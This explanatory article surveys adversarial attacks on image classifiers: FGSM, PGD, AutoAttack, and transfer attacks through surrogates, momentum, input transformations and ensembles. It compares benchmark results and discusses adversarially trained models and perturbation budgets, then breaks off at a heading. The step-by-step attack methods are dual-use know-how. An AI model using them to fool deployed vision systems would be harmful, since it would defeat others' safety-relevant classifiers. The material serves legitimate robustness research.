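# Transfer attacks on image classifiers and the testing of purification defences

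## Adversarial examples and how they are computed

An adversarial example is an image that has been changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that an image classifier mislabels it. The changed image usually looks the same as the original to a person. Researchers have studied the effect since the early 2010s and found early on that an example made on one classifier often fools another, even one with a different design and different training images. This makes transfer attacks possible, in which an attacker creates examples on their own model and uses them against a model they know little about. Purifiers are a type of defence that cleans an image before the classifier receives it. Developers have often tested purifiers on examples made against the classifier alone, and the value of such a test depends on how the examples are made.

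A colour image can be stored as a list of numbers, each between 0 and 1. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, with three colour values per pixel, the list has 150,528 entries. A classifier is a function f that takes this list x, returns one score z for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. This loss is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows as p_y falls towards zero.

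An attacker keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss, whereas training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. The attacker chooses the adjustments using the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. Each colour value in the image has one entry in the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, also used to compute gradients in training, computes all 150,528 entries in one backward pass through the network.

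Croce and Hein (2020) formally define adversarial examples in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, a second image x′ is an adversarial example when the classifier labels x′ incorrectly, x′ lies within a distance ε of x, and every colour value of x′ is in the valid range from 0 to 1. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. Under the most common distance, ℓ∞, no colour value may change by more than ε. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, ε is often 4/255.

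An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, whereas a targeted attack has to make it choose one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are much harder when the attacker cannot inspect the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports on a contest that Google Brain ran for the 2017 NIPS conference, in which teams attacked classifiers they had never seen. The best untargeted entry scored 78% across the defences, and the best targeted entry scored 40%.

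### Why many tiny changes add up

It seems odd that changes too small to see should overturn an answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained it with the simplest possible classifier, one whose score is a weighted sum of the colour values, w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. Add a change δ to the image and the score moves by

w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ.

Each δᵢ may be anything from −ε to +ε, so no single term can exceed ε|wᵢ|. Every term reaches that ceiling at once if the attacker sets δᵢ = +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. The largest possible change in the score is therefore

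ε · Σ |wᵢ|.

The change in the score is a sum with one term for each colour value in the image, so it can grow with the number of values even though the limit on each one stays the same. If the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the budget is 4/255, or about 0.0157, changing all 150,528 values can move the score by about 23.6, although each value contributes very little. This requires the sign of each change to agree with the sign of its weight. Random noise of the same strength has almost no effect because its terms are as likely to be negative as positive, and they mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, choosing the sign of each change at random typically moves the score by about 0.06, nearly 400 times less.

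Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves near-black-and-white digits readable, the error rate rose to 99%.

A neural network has no single list of weights w that applies to every image, but near any given image the gradient plays the same part. Putting the gradient in place of w gives the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

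x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves every colour value up or down by the full budget ε, whichever raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change the classification of an image by GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

Researchers dispute how far the linear account holds for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly. Many networks divide their input space into pieces and are linear within each one, so on the linear account an image and its FGSM version should lie in the same piece. They did not, and the path between them crossed more boundaries between pieces than a path in a random direction. This is strong evidence against the idea that a network is linear within the budget.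 It is weaker evidence against the account's arithmetic, since a score can rise across many pieces as well as within one. But it suggests that the gradient at the original image becomes less accurate along the path, which is a reason to take several short steps and recompute the gradient at each.

### PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated an attack as a search for the image with the highest loss within the budget, and made PGD the standard way to search. With the ℓ∞ limit, PGD runs as follows.

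1. Start from the original image and shift each colour value by a random amount between −ε and +ε, keeping it between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
3. Project back into the budget: where a value now differs from the original by more than ε, return it to the nearest permitted value.
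4. Clip to valid colours: anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

With a budget of 4/255 and a step of 1/255, a colour value that starts at 0.500 must stay between 0.484 and 0.516. If it has reached 0.514 and the gradient is positive, the next step raises it to 0.518 and the projection returns it to 0.516. Under the budget alone, a value that starts at 0.990 could rise to 1.006, but the clipping limits it to 1. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong class and takes steps that lower it.

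Without the random start, the same procedure is called the basic iterative method or I-FGSM, and papers on transfer mostly use the latter name. It can fool a network much more often than a single step does. In the benchmark *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) computed both attacks on a ResNet-50. FGSM at a budget of 16/255 fooled that network on 49.2% of images, and I-FGSM with ten steps fooled it on 99.6%.

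Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD tends to get stuck at poor local maxima. On small images the loss rose and levelled off after a few steps, and when they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around the same image, nearly all the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but this proved too optimistic as a guide to testing other people's defences.

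### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein traced PGD's failures to two causes, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of the correct class's score by (p_y − 1), where p_y is the probability of the correct class, and the gradient of each other score by that class's probability. When the classifier is almost certain of the right answer, all these factors are close to zero, and computer arithmetic can round the result to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. A developer could cause this by multiplying every score by 1,000, without changing any of the classifier's answers. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the gradients mislead the attacker although adversarial examples still exist.

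Their remedy was a different loss, the difference of logits ratio or DLR ("logits" are the raw scores):

DLR = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

Adding a constant to all the scores, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves this ratio unchanged. Croce and Hein also built Auto-PGD (APGD), which begins with a step of twice the budget, halves the step when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far. AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two older attacks of different kinds. Croce and Hein ran all four with a budget of 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images, against a classifier built to resist attack. The classifier got 634 of the images right before any attack.

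| Attack | How it searches | Images still right, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | APGD on the cross-entropy loss | 310 |
| APGD-DLR | APGD on the DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine likely wrong classes | 277 |
| FAB | Seeks the smallest change that gives a wrong answer, for the same number of classes | 284 |
| Square | Random search with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients | 468 |
| All four | An image counts as right only if every attack fails on it | 276 |

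Here the other three attacks together succeed on one image that APGD-DLR misses. Using several attacks mattered much more on another classifier, for the small ten-class images of CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 81.3% without attack, 79.7% under APGD-CE and 40.2% under all four attacks. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points.

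That record is for ordinary classifiers. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack, excluded models that make random choices, have zero gradients or run an optimisation loop on each input, because no standard attack was reliable on them. Many purifiers have at least one of these properties, and Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found AutoAttack weaker than PGD with averaged gradients on the purifiers they tested.

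### What the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the target, including its architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients. APGD and FAB need this access. All other access is black-box, which Kurakin and colleagues divide by whether the attacker may query the target. If so, the attacker can submit images and use the model's outputs, as Square does. If not, the attacker has to compute the examples on another model, called the surrogate, and hope that they also fool the target.

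A purifier makes "white-box" ambiguous, because an attacker may know the classifier but not the purifier. Lee and Kim reserve the term for an attacker who has full information on both. An attacker who has every weight of the classifier but no knowledge of the purifier knows much less, so it helps to check which of the two a paper means.

### Counting successes

The classifier in the table has a clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images it gets right, of 63.4% (634 of 1,000). Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 is 27.6% (276 of 1,000). The 366 images it got wrong without any attack count as errors in both figures.

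The success rate of the same attack on the same classifier depends on which images are counted. AutoAttack reduced the number of correctly classified images from 634 to 276, so it succeeded on 358 of the 634, or 56.5%. Wang and colleagues instead divide the number of wrong answers by the number of all adversarial examples submitted. If the attacker submits all 1,000 images, 724 answers are wrong and the success rate is 72.4%, which is 100% minus the robust accuracy.

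An image should count as robust only if no change within the budget fools the classifier, but Croce and colleagues point out that computing this exactly is intractable in general. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but an attack can fail even when a better one would succeed, because it tries only a tiny fraction of the allowed changes. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a weak attack overestimates it. The *RobustBench* documentation by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues lists the standard CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% at 8/255.

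Averaging over attacks also makes a defence look stronger than it is. The winning defence in the 2017 contest, a network that removed noise from the image before classification, scored 95.3% across all attacks, but it got only 11.8% of the images right under the attack that worked best against it.

### The ImageNet test sets

Attacks are slow to compute, so researchers rarely run them on ImageNet's full validation set, the labelled photographs held back from training. Croce and Hein used 1,000 of these, and the standard *RobustBench* evaluation uses 5,000.

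Studies of transfer mostly use a different set, from the NIPS contest. The organisers, Kurakin and colleagues, wanted photographs that no entrant could have trained on, so they collected images that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They gave the teams 1,000 images for developing their methods and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring, with budgets of 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255. The 1,000 development images became the usual test set for transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues still used them in 2026, shrinking them from 299 by 299 pixels to 224 by 224.

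*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, criticises the set because some of its images have watermarks or look edited, and all are the same size. Its more serious criticism is that an attacker is credited with success on images that the target would have misclassified anyway. If the target classifies 95% of the clean images correctly, 50 of the 1,000 would count as successes without being altered. The organisers of a later contest, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), avoided this by choosing 15 validation images per class that the target models already classified correctly. Clean accuracy on such a set is 100% by construction, so the two ways of computing the success rate give the same number.

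## Why examples made on one classifier fool another

In a transfer attack, the attacker sends no queries to the target and has no access to its gradients. The attacker instead uses the gradients of a surrogate, another classifier, to make adversarial examples. An example transfers if it also fools the target. Most researchers let the attacker use a surrogate trained on the same images as the target, usually ImageNet's, which gives the attacker a considerable advantage.

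### A step computed on the wrong model

Call the gradient of the target's loss at an image t, and the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same image s. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about t·δ. This is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight slope near the image. The fast gradient sign method on the surrogate sets δ = ε · sign(s), so the target's loss rises by about

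ε · (t · sign(s)).

An attacker with white-box access would use the signs of t instead and get the largest first-order rise that the budget allows,

ε · ‖t‖₁,

where ‖t‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of t's entries. Here is the calculation for an image with only four colour values.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target gradient t | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 | |
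| Surrogate gradient s | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | |
| Rise from the surrogate's signs | 0.5ε | −0.3ε | 0.2ε | 0.1ε | 0.5ε |
| Rise from the target's own signs | 0.5ε | 0.3ε | 0.2ε | 0.1ε | 1.1ε |

The transferred step achieves about 45% of the white-box rise. The surrogate has the wrong sign on only one value, but this reduces the rise by 0.6ε, because the step loses 0.3ε there instead of gaining 0.3ε. The sizes of the surrogate's entries do not affect a single signed step, so the result would be the same if its second entry were 0.001 instead of 0.2.

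More generally, if a share q of ‖t‖₁ lies on colour values where the two signs agree, the rise is (2q − 1) · ε‖t‖₁, so the attacker gains nothing when q is 50%. In the example, q is 0.8/1.1, or 73%.

On a full-sized image, the attack may still work when q is close to 50%. For the earlier linear classifier, whose weights all have size 0.01, a 4/255 step using a surrogate whose signs agree on 55% of the values moves the score by about 2.4. A white-box step of the same size moves it by 23.6, and a step with random signs moves it by 0.06.

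Even where the approximation holds, a higher loss does not guarantee a wrong answer, since a target classifier that was confident enough in the correct class may still choose it. Targeted attacks, which must produce a chosen class, transfer much less well than attacks that only need to cause an error. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an attack called DeCoWA, which warps the image at random while computing gradients on a ResNet-50, fooled a VGG-16 on 98.7% of images at a budget of 16/255. The targeted version succeeded on 20.7% at the same budget, even with 300 steps instead of ten.

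A stronger white-box attack can also transfer worse. I-FGSM easily beats the single-step FGSM on the surrogate, but Wang and colleagues found the reverse on the VGG-16 at 16/255, with 54.6% for FGSM and 36.5% for I-FGSM. They describe this as overfitting, because the repeated steps exploit details of the surrogate that the target does not share. Nearly all the work on improving transfer is an attempt to prevent this overfitting.

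### Three benchmarks

Most of the comparative evidence comes from Wang and colleagues and two earlier benchmarks. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented TA-Bench in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, and Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented theirs in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*.

| | Li and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
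|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | More than 30 | 23 | More than 100 |
| Surrogates | Ten, of several designs | Mainly ResNet-50 | Mainly ResNet-50 |
| Targets | 25 undefended models | Four undefended models, 11 defences | Seven other undefended models, five defences |
| Images | 5,000 that every target classifies correctly | 5,000 that four standard models classify correctly | The 1,000 NIPS contest images |
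| Main budget | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255 |

All three use ℓ∞ budgets well above 4/255, and transfer falls steeply as the budget shrinks. TA-Bench reports the target models' accuracy, so the attack success rate is 100% minus that figure.

The targets are mainly convolutional networks and vision transformers. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet, VGG, DenseNet and Inception, slide small filters across the image. Vision transformers, such as ViT and Swin, cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Examples made on convolutional networks transfer poorly to vision transformers. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, examples that I-FGSM computed on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled the ViT on only 7.5% of images.

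### Why two models' gradients should agree

The first-order formula gives a condition for transfer but does not explain why separately trained networks would meet it. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count at least ten main theories and complain that researchers tested the older ones with simple attacks, very large budgets and undefended models. Three of the theories come up most often.

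Demontis and colleagues proposed in 2019 that transfer depends on how well the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's and on how complex the surrogate is. The loss of a complex surrogate is irregular, so its gradient changes direction over short distances and reflects those local irregularities. A smoother surrogate should give directions that also work on other models. Zhao and colleagues found results consistent with this when they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions that other researchers had modified to improve transfer, mostly by making them smoother. Plain PGD on the ordinary network fooled a DenseNet-121 on 79.6% of images at 16/255. The IAA version, which has a smoother activation function and reweighted connections between layers, raised this to 99.5%.

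IAA was also a poor classifier. It got only 34.9% of the unattacked images right, and its outputs resembled the target's less than those of the ordinary network did. So a surrogate can supply useful gradients without agreeing with the target's predictions. Zhao and colleagues also report that transfer correlates negatively with a surrogate's accuracy, interpretability and similarity to the target, but six surrogates and one target are too few to support that conclusion. Another modified network, LinBP, scored the same as the original on all those measures yet reached 98.1% at 16/255, so something else must account for the gain.

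The second idea explains where the alignment might come from. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that images contain "non-robust features", faint patterns that people do not notice but that correlate with the correct labels. Two models trained on the same images will both learn to use these patterns, so an attack that alters them to fool one model also misleads the other. On this view, adversarial examples are a side effect of learning the data well.

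This theory doesn't explain why transfer varies so much between models trained on the same images. Wang and colleagues report that examples made on a ResNet-50 at 16/255 fooled a VGG-16 on 57.9% of images and a ViT on 14.5%. The attack used momentum, a refinement of I-FGSM explained below. Differences in architecture may lead models to pick up different patterns, but this has to be added to the theory. Architecture doesn't explain all the variation either. Li and colleagues made examples on three transformers, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, which share one architecture but differ in training. With the same attack at 8/255, average success against the other models was 64.1%, 81.4% and 75.3% respectively.

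The third idea is that an attack should look for an adversarial example in a flat region of high loss. If the target's loss landscape resembles the surrogate's but is slightly displaced, a point on a narrow peak of the surrogate's loss may have a much lower loss on the target, whereas a point in the middle of a broad plateau probably still has a high loss. MEF and PGN, the two best attacks in the gradient-based category of Wang and colleagues' benchmark, both look for flat regions, and fooled the ViT on 68.4% and 50.1% of images respectively at 16/255.

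This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both attacks compute gradients at several points around the current image, and averaging gradients helps transfer whether or not the result is flat. Djilani and colleagues describe the published results on flatness as conflicting. The argument also depends on the two landscapes already being similar, which is what the other theories are meant to explain. It seems most plausible that shared features produce a partial alignment, and that smooth surrogates and flat solutions help an attacker exploit it.

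### Repairing PGD

**Momentum.** PGD and I-FGSM take each step from the gradient at a single point, so one unrepresentative gradient can send the image the wrong way. Momentum keeps a running total of past gradients:

gₖ₊₁ = μ · gₖ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁,

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(gₖ₊₁)).

Here k is the step number, α is the step size and Π puts the image back within the budget. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ1 norm stops a single large gradient from dominating the total. The factor μ sets how much of the total from earlier steps to keep, and is usually 1, which keeps all of it. With μ = 0 the method is the same as I-FGSM.

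Suppose the gradient for one colour value, after the division and in arbitrary units, is 3, −2, 2 and −1 over four steps. I-FGSM moves the value up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. Momentum uses the running totals, which are 3, 1, 3 and 2. These are all positive, so it moves the value up four times. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the VGG-16 at 16/255, momentum raised the success rate from I-FGSM's 36.5% to 57.9%.

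Two variants of momentum evaluate the gradient slightly ahead of the current image. NI moves ahead along the whole running total of gradients, and PI along only the latest gradient. Zhao and colleagues found PI the best of the three at 16/255, with 92.1% success on the DenseNet-121 against 87.2% for NI and 85.7% for plain momentum. All three worked best within ten steps, and more steps could make the examples transfer worse. The choice between them hardly matters in a stronger attack. When Li and colleagues combined each with several random transformations at 8/255, average success was between 57.5% and 57.6% for all three.

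**Random transformations.** A perturbation that PGD computes on one fixed image can depend on exactly how the pixels line up with the surrogate's filters. The remedy is to transform the image at random before each gradient:

g = ∇ₓL(f(T(x)), y).

The best-known version, DI, slightly enlarges or shrinks the image and pads it. The attack then has to find changes that still work after resizing and padding, and such changes are more likely to work on another model. Adding DI to momentum raised the success rate on the ViT from 14.5% to 27.5% at 16/255, according to Wang and colleagues. Other versions shift the image, darken it, add noise, or mix in part of another photograph. The attacker can also average the gradients over several transformed copies at each step, which is slower but nearly always helps. A more recent attack, OPS, also perturbs the copies at random. It fooled the same ViT on 90.6%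 of images at 16/255.

To find out why some transformations work better, Zhao and colleagues measured how far each one changed the surrogate's score for its predicted class. DI changed it by 0.23 and shifting changed it by 0.0017, while the others changed it by less or in the wrong direction. DI also transferred best, which supports the idea that variety is what matters, though the remaining methods do not rank in quite the same order on the two measures.

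**Ensembles.** PGD on a single surrogate exploits that model's weaknesses, whether or not other models share them. An attacker with several surrogates can average their losses, scores or probabilities. In the four-value example, suppose a second surrogate has the gradient (0.3, −0.4, 0.1, 0.1). Its signs alone would raise the target's loss by 0.9ε. The average of the two surrogate gradients is (0.35, −0.1, 0.2, −0.05), whose signs all match the target's, so the loss rises by the full 1.1ε. Each surrogate had the wrong sign in a different place, and averaging corrected both errors. Averaging can't correct a mistake that all the surrogates make.

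That may be why attacking an ensemble of similar models helps less against a different family of models. Wang and colleagues ran the momentum attack on four convolutional networks together. With a budget of 16/255, it fooled Swin on 65.3% of images, up from 28.1% with the ResNet-50 alone, but the ViT on only 32.2%, up from 14.5%. Ghost, which builds its ensemble by randomly altering a single network, fooled Swin on only 9.9% at the same budget.

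**Feature-level losses.** PGD's usual loss depends only on the final class scores, and a network's last layers are the most specific to it. The middle layers respond to textures, parts and shapes that other networks also detect, so an attacker can instead maximise the distance between the middle-layer outputs for the altered and original images. Zhao and colleagues compared layers of a ResNet-50 and found that a middle layer consistently worked best and the last layer worked much worse.

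Transfer also depends on which features the attack disturbs. FIA weights features by their importance to the surrogate's decision. At 16/255, it fooled a ViT on 61.8% of images, compared with 21.2% for PGD. An older attack, AA, treats all features alike and ignores the class scores. At 16/255, it fooled the DenseNet-121 on 61.8% of images, fewer than PGD's 79.6%.

PGD uses the surrogate's gradients as they are, although the surrogate was trained for accuracy and not for attacking other models. LinBP and SGM change how the gradient passes back through the surrogate. Many networks contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and then pass no gradient back. LinBP passes the gradient back as if these units were not there. SGM is for networks with shortcuts between layers, such as ResNet, and gives more weight to the gradient that returns through those shortcuts.

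Other methods retrain the surrogate. LGV continues training at a high learning rate and attacks the resulting series of models, and MoreBayesian draws variants from an estimated distribution of plausible weights. Li and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 and used the same strong attack at 8/255 throughout. The average success rate was 64.3% for the original network, 68.2% for LGV and 72.9% for MoreBayesian.

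### Unequal comparisons

Papers that propose a new attack usually report that it beats previous ones. The benchmarks show that many of these wins came from the setup of the comparison.

The number of transformed copies is the clearest case. VT, which adds random noise to the copies, appeared stronger than DI when VT used 20 copies per step and DI used one. Zhao and colleagues reproduced this with a perturbation limit of 16/255, an Inception-v3 surrogate and a ResNet-50 target. The success rate was 68.6% for VT and 65.4% for DI. When they gave DI 20 copies as well, its success rate rose to 76.5%. With equal numbers of copies, DI, published in 2019, beat every later attack of its type that they tested.

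Li and colleagues ran a similar check on VT, IR and TAIG, three attacks whose inventors had credited their success to more elaborate ideas. For each attack, they built a simple baseline that used the same kind of random change to the image and the same number of gradients per step. Each baseline transferred better than the corresponding attack.

The second problem they found is that each new idea is added to plain I-FGSM, which is easy to improve on. NAA, a feature-level attack, raised average success at 8/255 from I-FGSM's 8.4% to 27.4%. Li and colleagues then searched for the best combination of existing techniques. The result combined random noise, random removal of patches of the perturbation, DI, shifting and PI momentum, with a single transformed copy per step, and reached 57.6% at 8/255. Adding more to this combination did not always help. Success was 57.4% with NAA, 55.9% with other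 photographs mixed in, and 45.9% with FIA.

The choice of surrogate also affects such rankings. Li and colleagues found that transformers were generally better surrogates than older convolutional networks. Using SGM with their combined attack at 8/255, they measured an average success rate of 71.2% from a ViT-B and 68.0% from a ResNet-50. The two surrogates differed much more on individual targets. The ResNet-50's examples fooled a VGG-19 on 97.3% of images and the ViT-B on 51.7%, while the ViT-B's fooled the VGG-19 on 71.7% and the ResNet-50 on 70.0%. A paper that tested only on older convolutional networks would have ranked the ResNet-50 as the better surrogate.

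Unrealistic details in the test have less effect, but they all make attacks look more successful. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop an image first, and many papers left these steps out. In TA-Bench, restoring them reduced the success rate of I-FGSM examples made on a ResNet-50, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, from 13.8% to 12.2%. Wang and colleagues add that some papers test unrounded pixel values that no image file could hold, and recommend saving each adversarial example as an ordinary image before testing it.

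Wang and colleagues report that several newer momentum-style attacks fail to beat VMI, the version of VT that includes momentum. On the ViT at 16/255, VMI reached 31.9%, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM reached 13.2% and 15.1%. Their benchmark does not settle every comparison, because it fixes the perturbation budget, step size and number of steps, but many of the attacks compute several gradients per step and so use far more computation. This probably explains why Admix, which mixes in other photographs, beats DI by 32.5% to 27.5% on the ViT at 16/255. When Zhao and colleagues used five copies for each attack, DI led by 36.9% to 26.5% on their ViT at the same perturbation budget.

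The benchmark's averages also include the surrogate, on which nearly every attack succeeds. Excluding it lowers the average success rate for I-FGSM at 16/255 from 27.7% to 21.7%.

The benchmarks differ most on generative attacks, in which the attacker trains a network to produce perturbations directly. Zhao and colleagues rate these attacks the best overall at 16/255, while Li and colleagues found them well behind the combined attack at 8/255. The different perturbation budgets explain much of this gap. In Zhao and colleagues' own results, the generative attack CDA fooled the ViT on 82.1% of images at 16/255 but only 15.9% at 8/255, where DI fooled it on 20.7%. The large perturbations are also easy to see. Ten graduate students compared images from all the attacks at 16/255 and rated those from generative attacks lowest in visual quality.

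Zhao and colleagues also tested a commercial system, Google Cloud Vision, whose architecture and training data an attacker would not know. At 16/255, PGD on a ResNet-50 changed Cloud Vision's top label for 55% of images, and the generative attack GAPF changed it for 94%. They tested only 100 images per attack and counted any change of label, so these numbers are not comparable with the others. The results still suggest that attacks can transfer when the attacker has no access to the target's training images.

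### Transfer to and from adversarially trained models

Adversarial training is the standard way to build a classifier that resists attack. The developer computes adversarial examples against the model throughout its training and trains it to label them correctly. Transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates have very little effect on such models, although some published success rates obscure this.

Zhao and colleagues report that PGD examples made on a ResNet-50 had a success rate of 22.1% at 16/255 against an adversarially trained classifier. That classifier got 22.2% of the same images wrong before any attack, so the attack did not increase its error rate. The other attacks in the benchmark scored between 21.7% and 26.0%, except for RFA, which uses an adversarially trained model as its surrogate and reached 62.0% at 16/255.

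Djilani and colleagues studied the same question at 4/255, on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. Using an ordinary surrogate, LGV fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images but an adversarially trained one on only 2.9%. No other pure transfer attack did better against the adversarially trained network. AutoAttack, with full access to that network's gradients, succeeded on 43.8% at 4/255. A low transfer rate is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because a network can have many adversarial examples that attacks using an ordinary surrogate miss.

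Djilani and colleagues then compared an ordinary WideResNet-101-2 surrogate with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture, using ensembles for two of the attacks. Against robust targets at a budget of 4/255, robust surrogates raised the success rate by an average of about 6.4 percentage points. Ghost's success rate, for example, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against a Swin-L, one of the most robust models available. Against an ordinary ResNet-50 at the same budget, ordinary surrogates did better by an average of 35.2 points.

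This fits the theory of non-robust features fairly well. Adversarial training discourages a model from using faint patterns, so examples made from its gradients should do little to mislead an ordinary model and more to mislead another robust one.

In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) later reached a different answer about ordinary targets. They collected ordinary and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They computed examples at 16/255 with MIG, a momentum attack that averages gradients along a path from a black image to the photograph, and measured how often the targets still classified 2,000 images correctly.

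| Surrogates | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets at 16/255 | Accuracy of ordinary targets at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Lower accuracy means better transfer. The paper concludes that adversarially trained models are the better surrogates for both kinds of target, and that robust models are especially vulnerable to examples made on other robust models. The first conclusion compares surrogates on the same targets, so it does not depend on how accurate those targets were without an attack. The second compares different targets, and adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so some of the errors behind the 13.2% may have nothing to do with the attack.

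The two studies agree that robust surrogates work best against robust targets. They disagree about ordinary targets, most likely because they used different budgets. RFA's surrogate had been trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, so an attack kept within that limit would seldom fool it and would have little to transfer. At 8/255, RFA fooled Zhao and colleagues' DenseNet-121 on 22.7% of images, compared with 53.9% for PGD with an ordinary surrogate. At 16/255, RFA fooled DenseNet-121 on 77.7% of images and the ViT on 73.3%, compared with 79.6% and 21.2% for PGD. The two studies also differ in their attacks and in how strongly they trained their models, so the budget may not be the only cause.

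A surrogate with only slight adversarial training avoids most of this trade-off for ordinary targets. Zhao and colleagues tested one trained against very small changes, and examples made on it fooled the DenseNet-121 on 92.9% of images at 8/255 and 99.1% at 16/255. They fooled the adversarially trained classifier on 24.8% of images at 16/255, barely better than examples from an ordinary surrogate, so an attacker still has to guess how the target was trained.

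## What a perturbation budget of 4/255 means for ImageNet

The same attack can look powerful at a budget of 16/255 and nearly useless at 4/255, so a transfer rate means little without its budget. With δ = x′ − x for the change to the image, the ℓ∞ budget is the condition

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

An ordinary image file stores each colour value as an eight-bit whole number from 0 to 255, which software divides by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 4/255 therefore lets each value change by at most four levels. For example, a red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. The limit applies separately to the red, green and blue values of each pixel, so an attacker can make a pixel redder and less blue at the same time.

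Four levels are about 1.6% of the range, but the attacker can change all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 image. Each value has nine permitted settings unless it is close to 0 or 255, and the number of different images within the budget has more than 143,000 digits.

### The size of the whole change

The ℓ∞ distance ignores how many values change. The ℓ2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance, takes all of them into account:

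‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

The ℓ2 size of a perturbation is largest when every value changes by the full ε, which gives ε√d for an image with d values. At 4/255 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, the maximum is 0.0157 × 388, or about 6.09. A 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the maximum at the usual budget of 8/255 is about 1.74. The ImageNet budget therefore allows an ℓ2 change 3.5 times as large, even though its limit on each value is half that for CIFAR-10.

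Engineers often measure damage to an image with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB). A higher PSNR means that the altered image is closer to the original. On the scale from 0 to 1,

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean of δᵢ²).

In the worst case every δᵢ² equals ε², and the PSNR is −20 · log₁₀ ε, whatever the size of the image.

| Budget | Levels per value | Largest ℓ2 size at 224 × 224 | Lowest PSNR |
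|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 1.52 | 48.1 dB |
| 4/255 | 4 | 6.09 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 8 | 12.17 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 16 | 24.34 | 24.0 dB |

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplies the largest possible mean squared change by 16. The fast gradient sign method produces the largest change each budget allows, except where clipping limits it. Random noise spread evenly between −4/255 and +4/255 changes the image less, giving a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 40.9 dB.

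### Budgets in other norms

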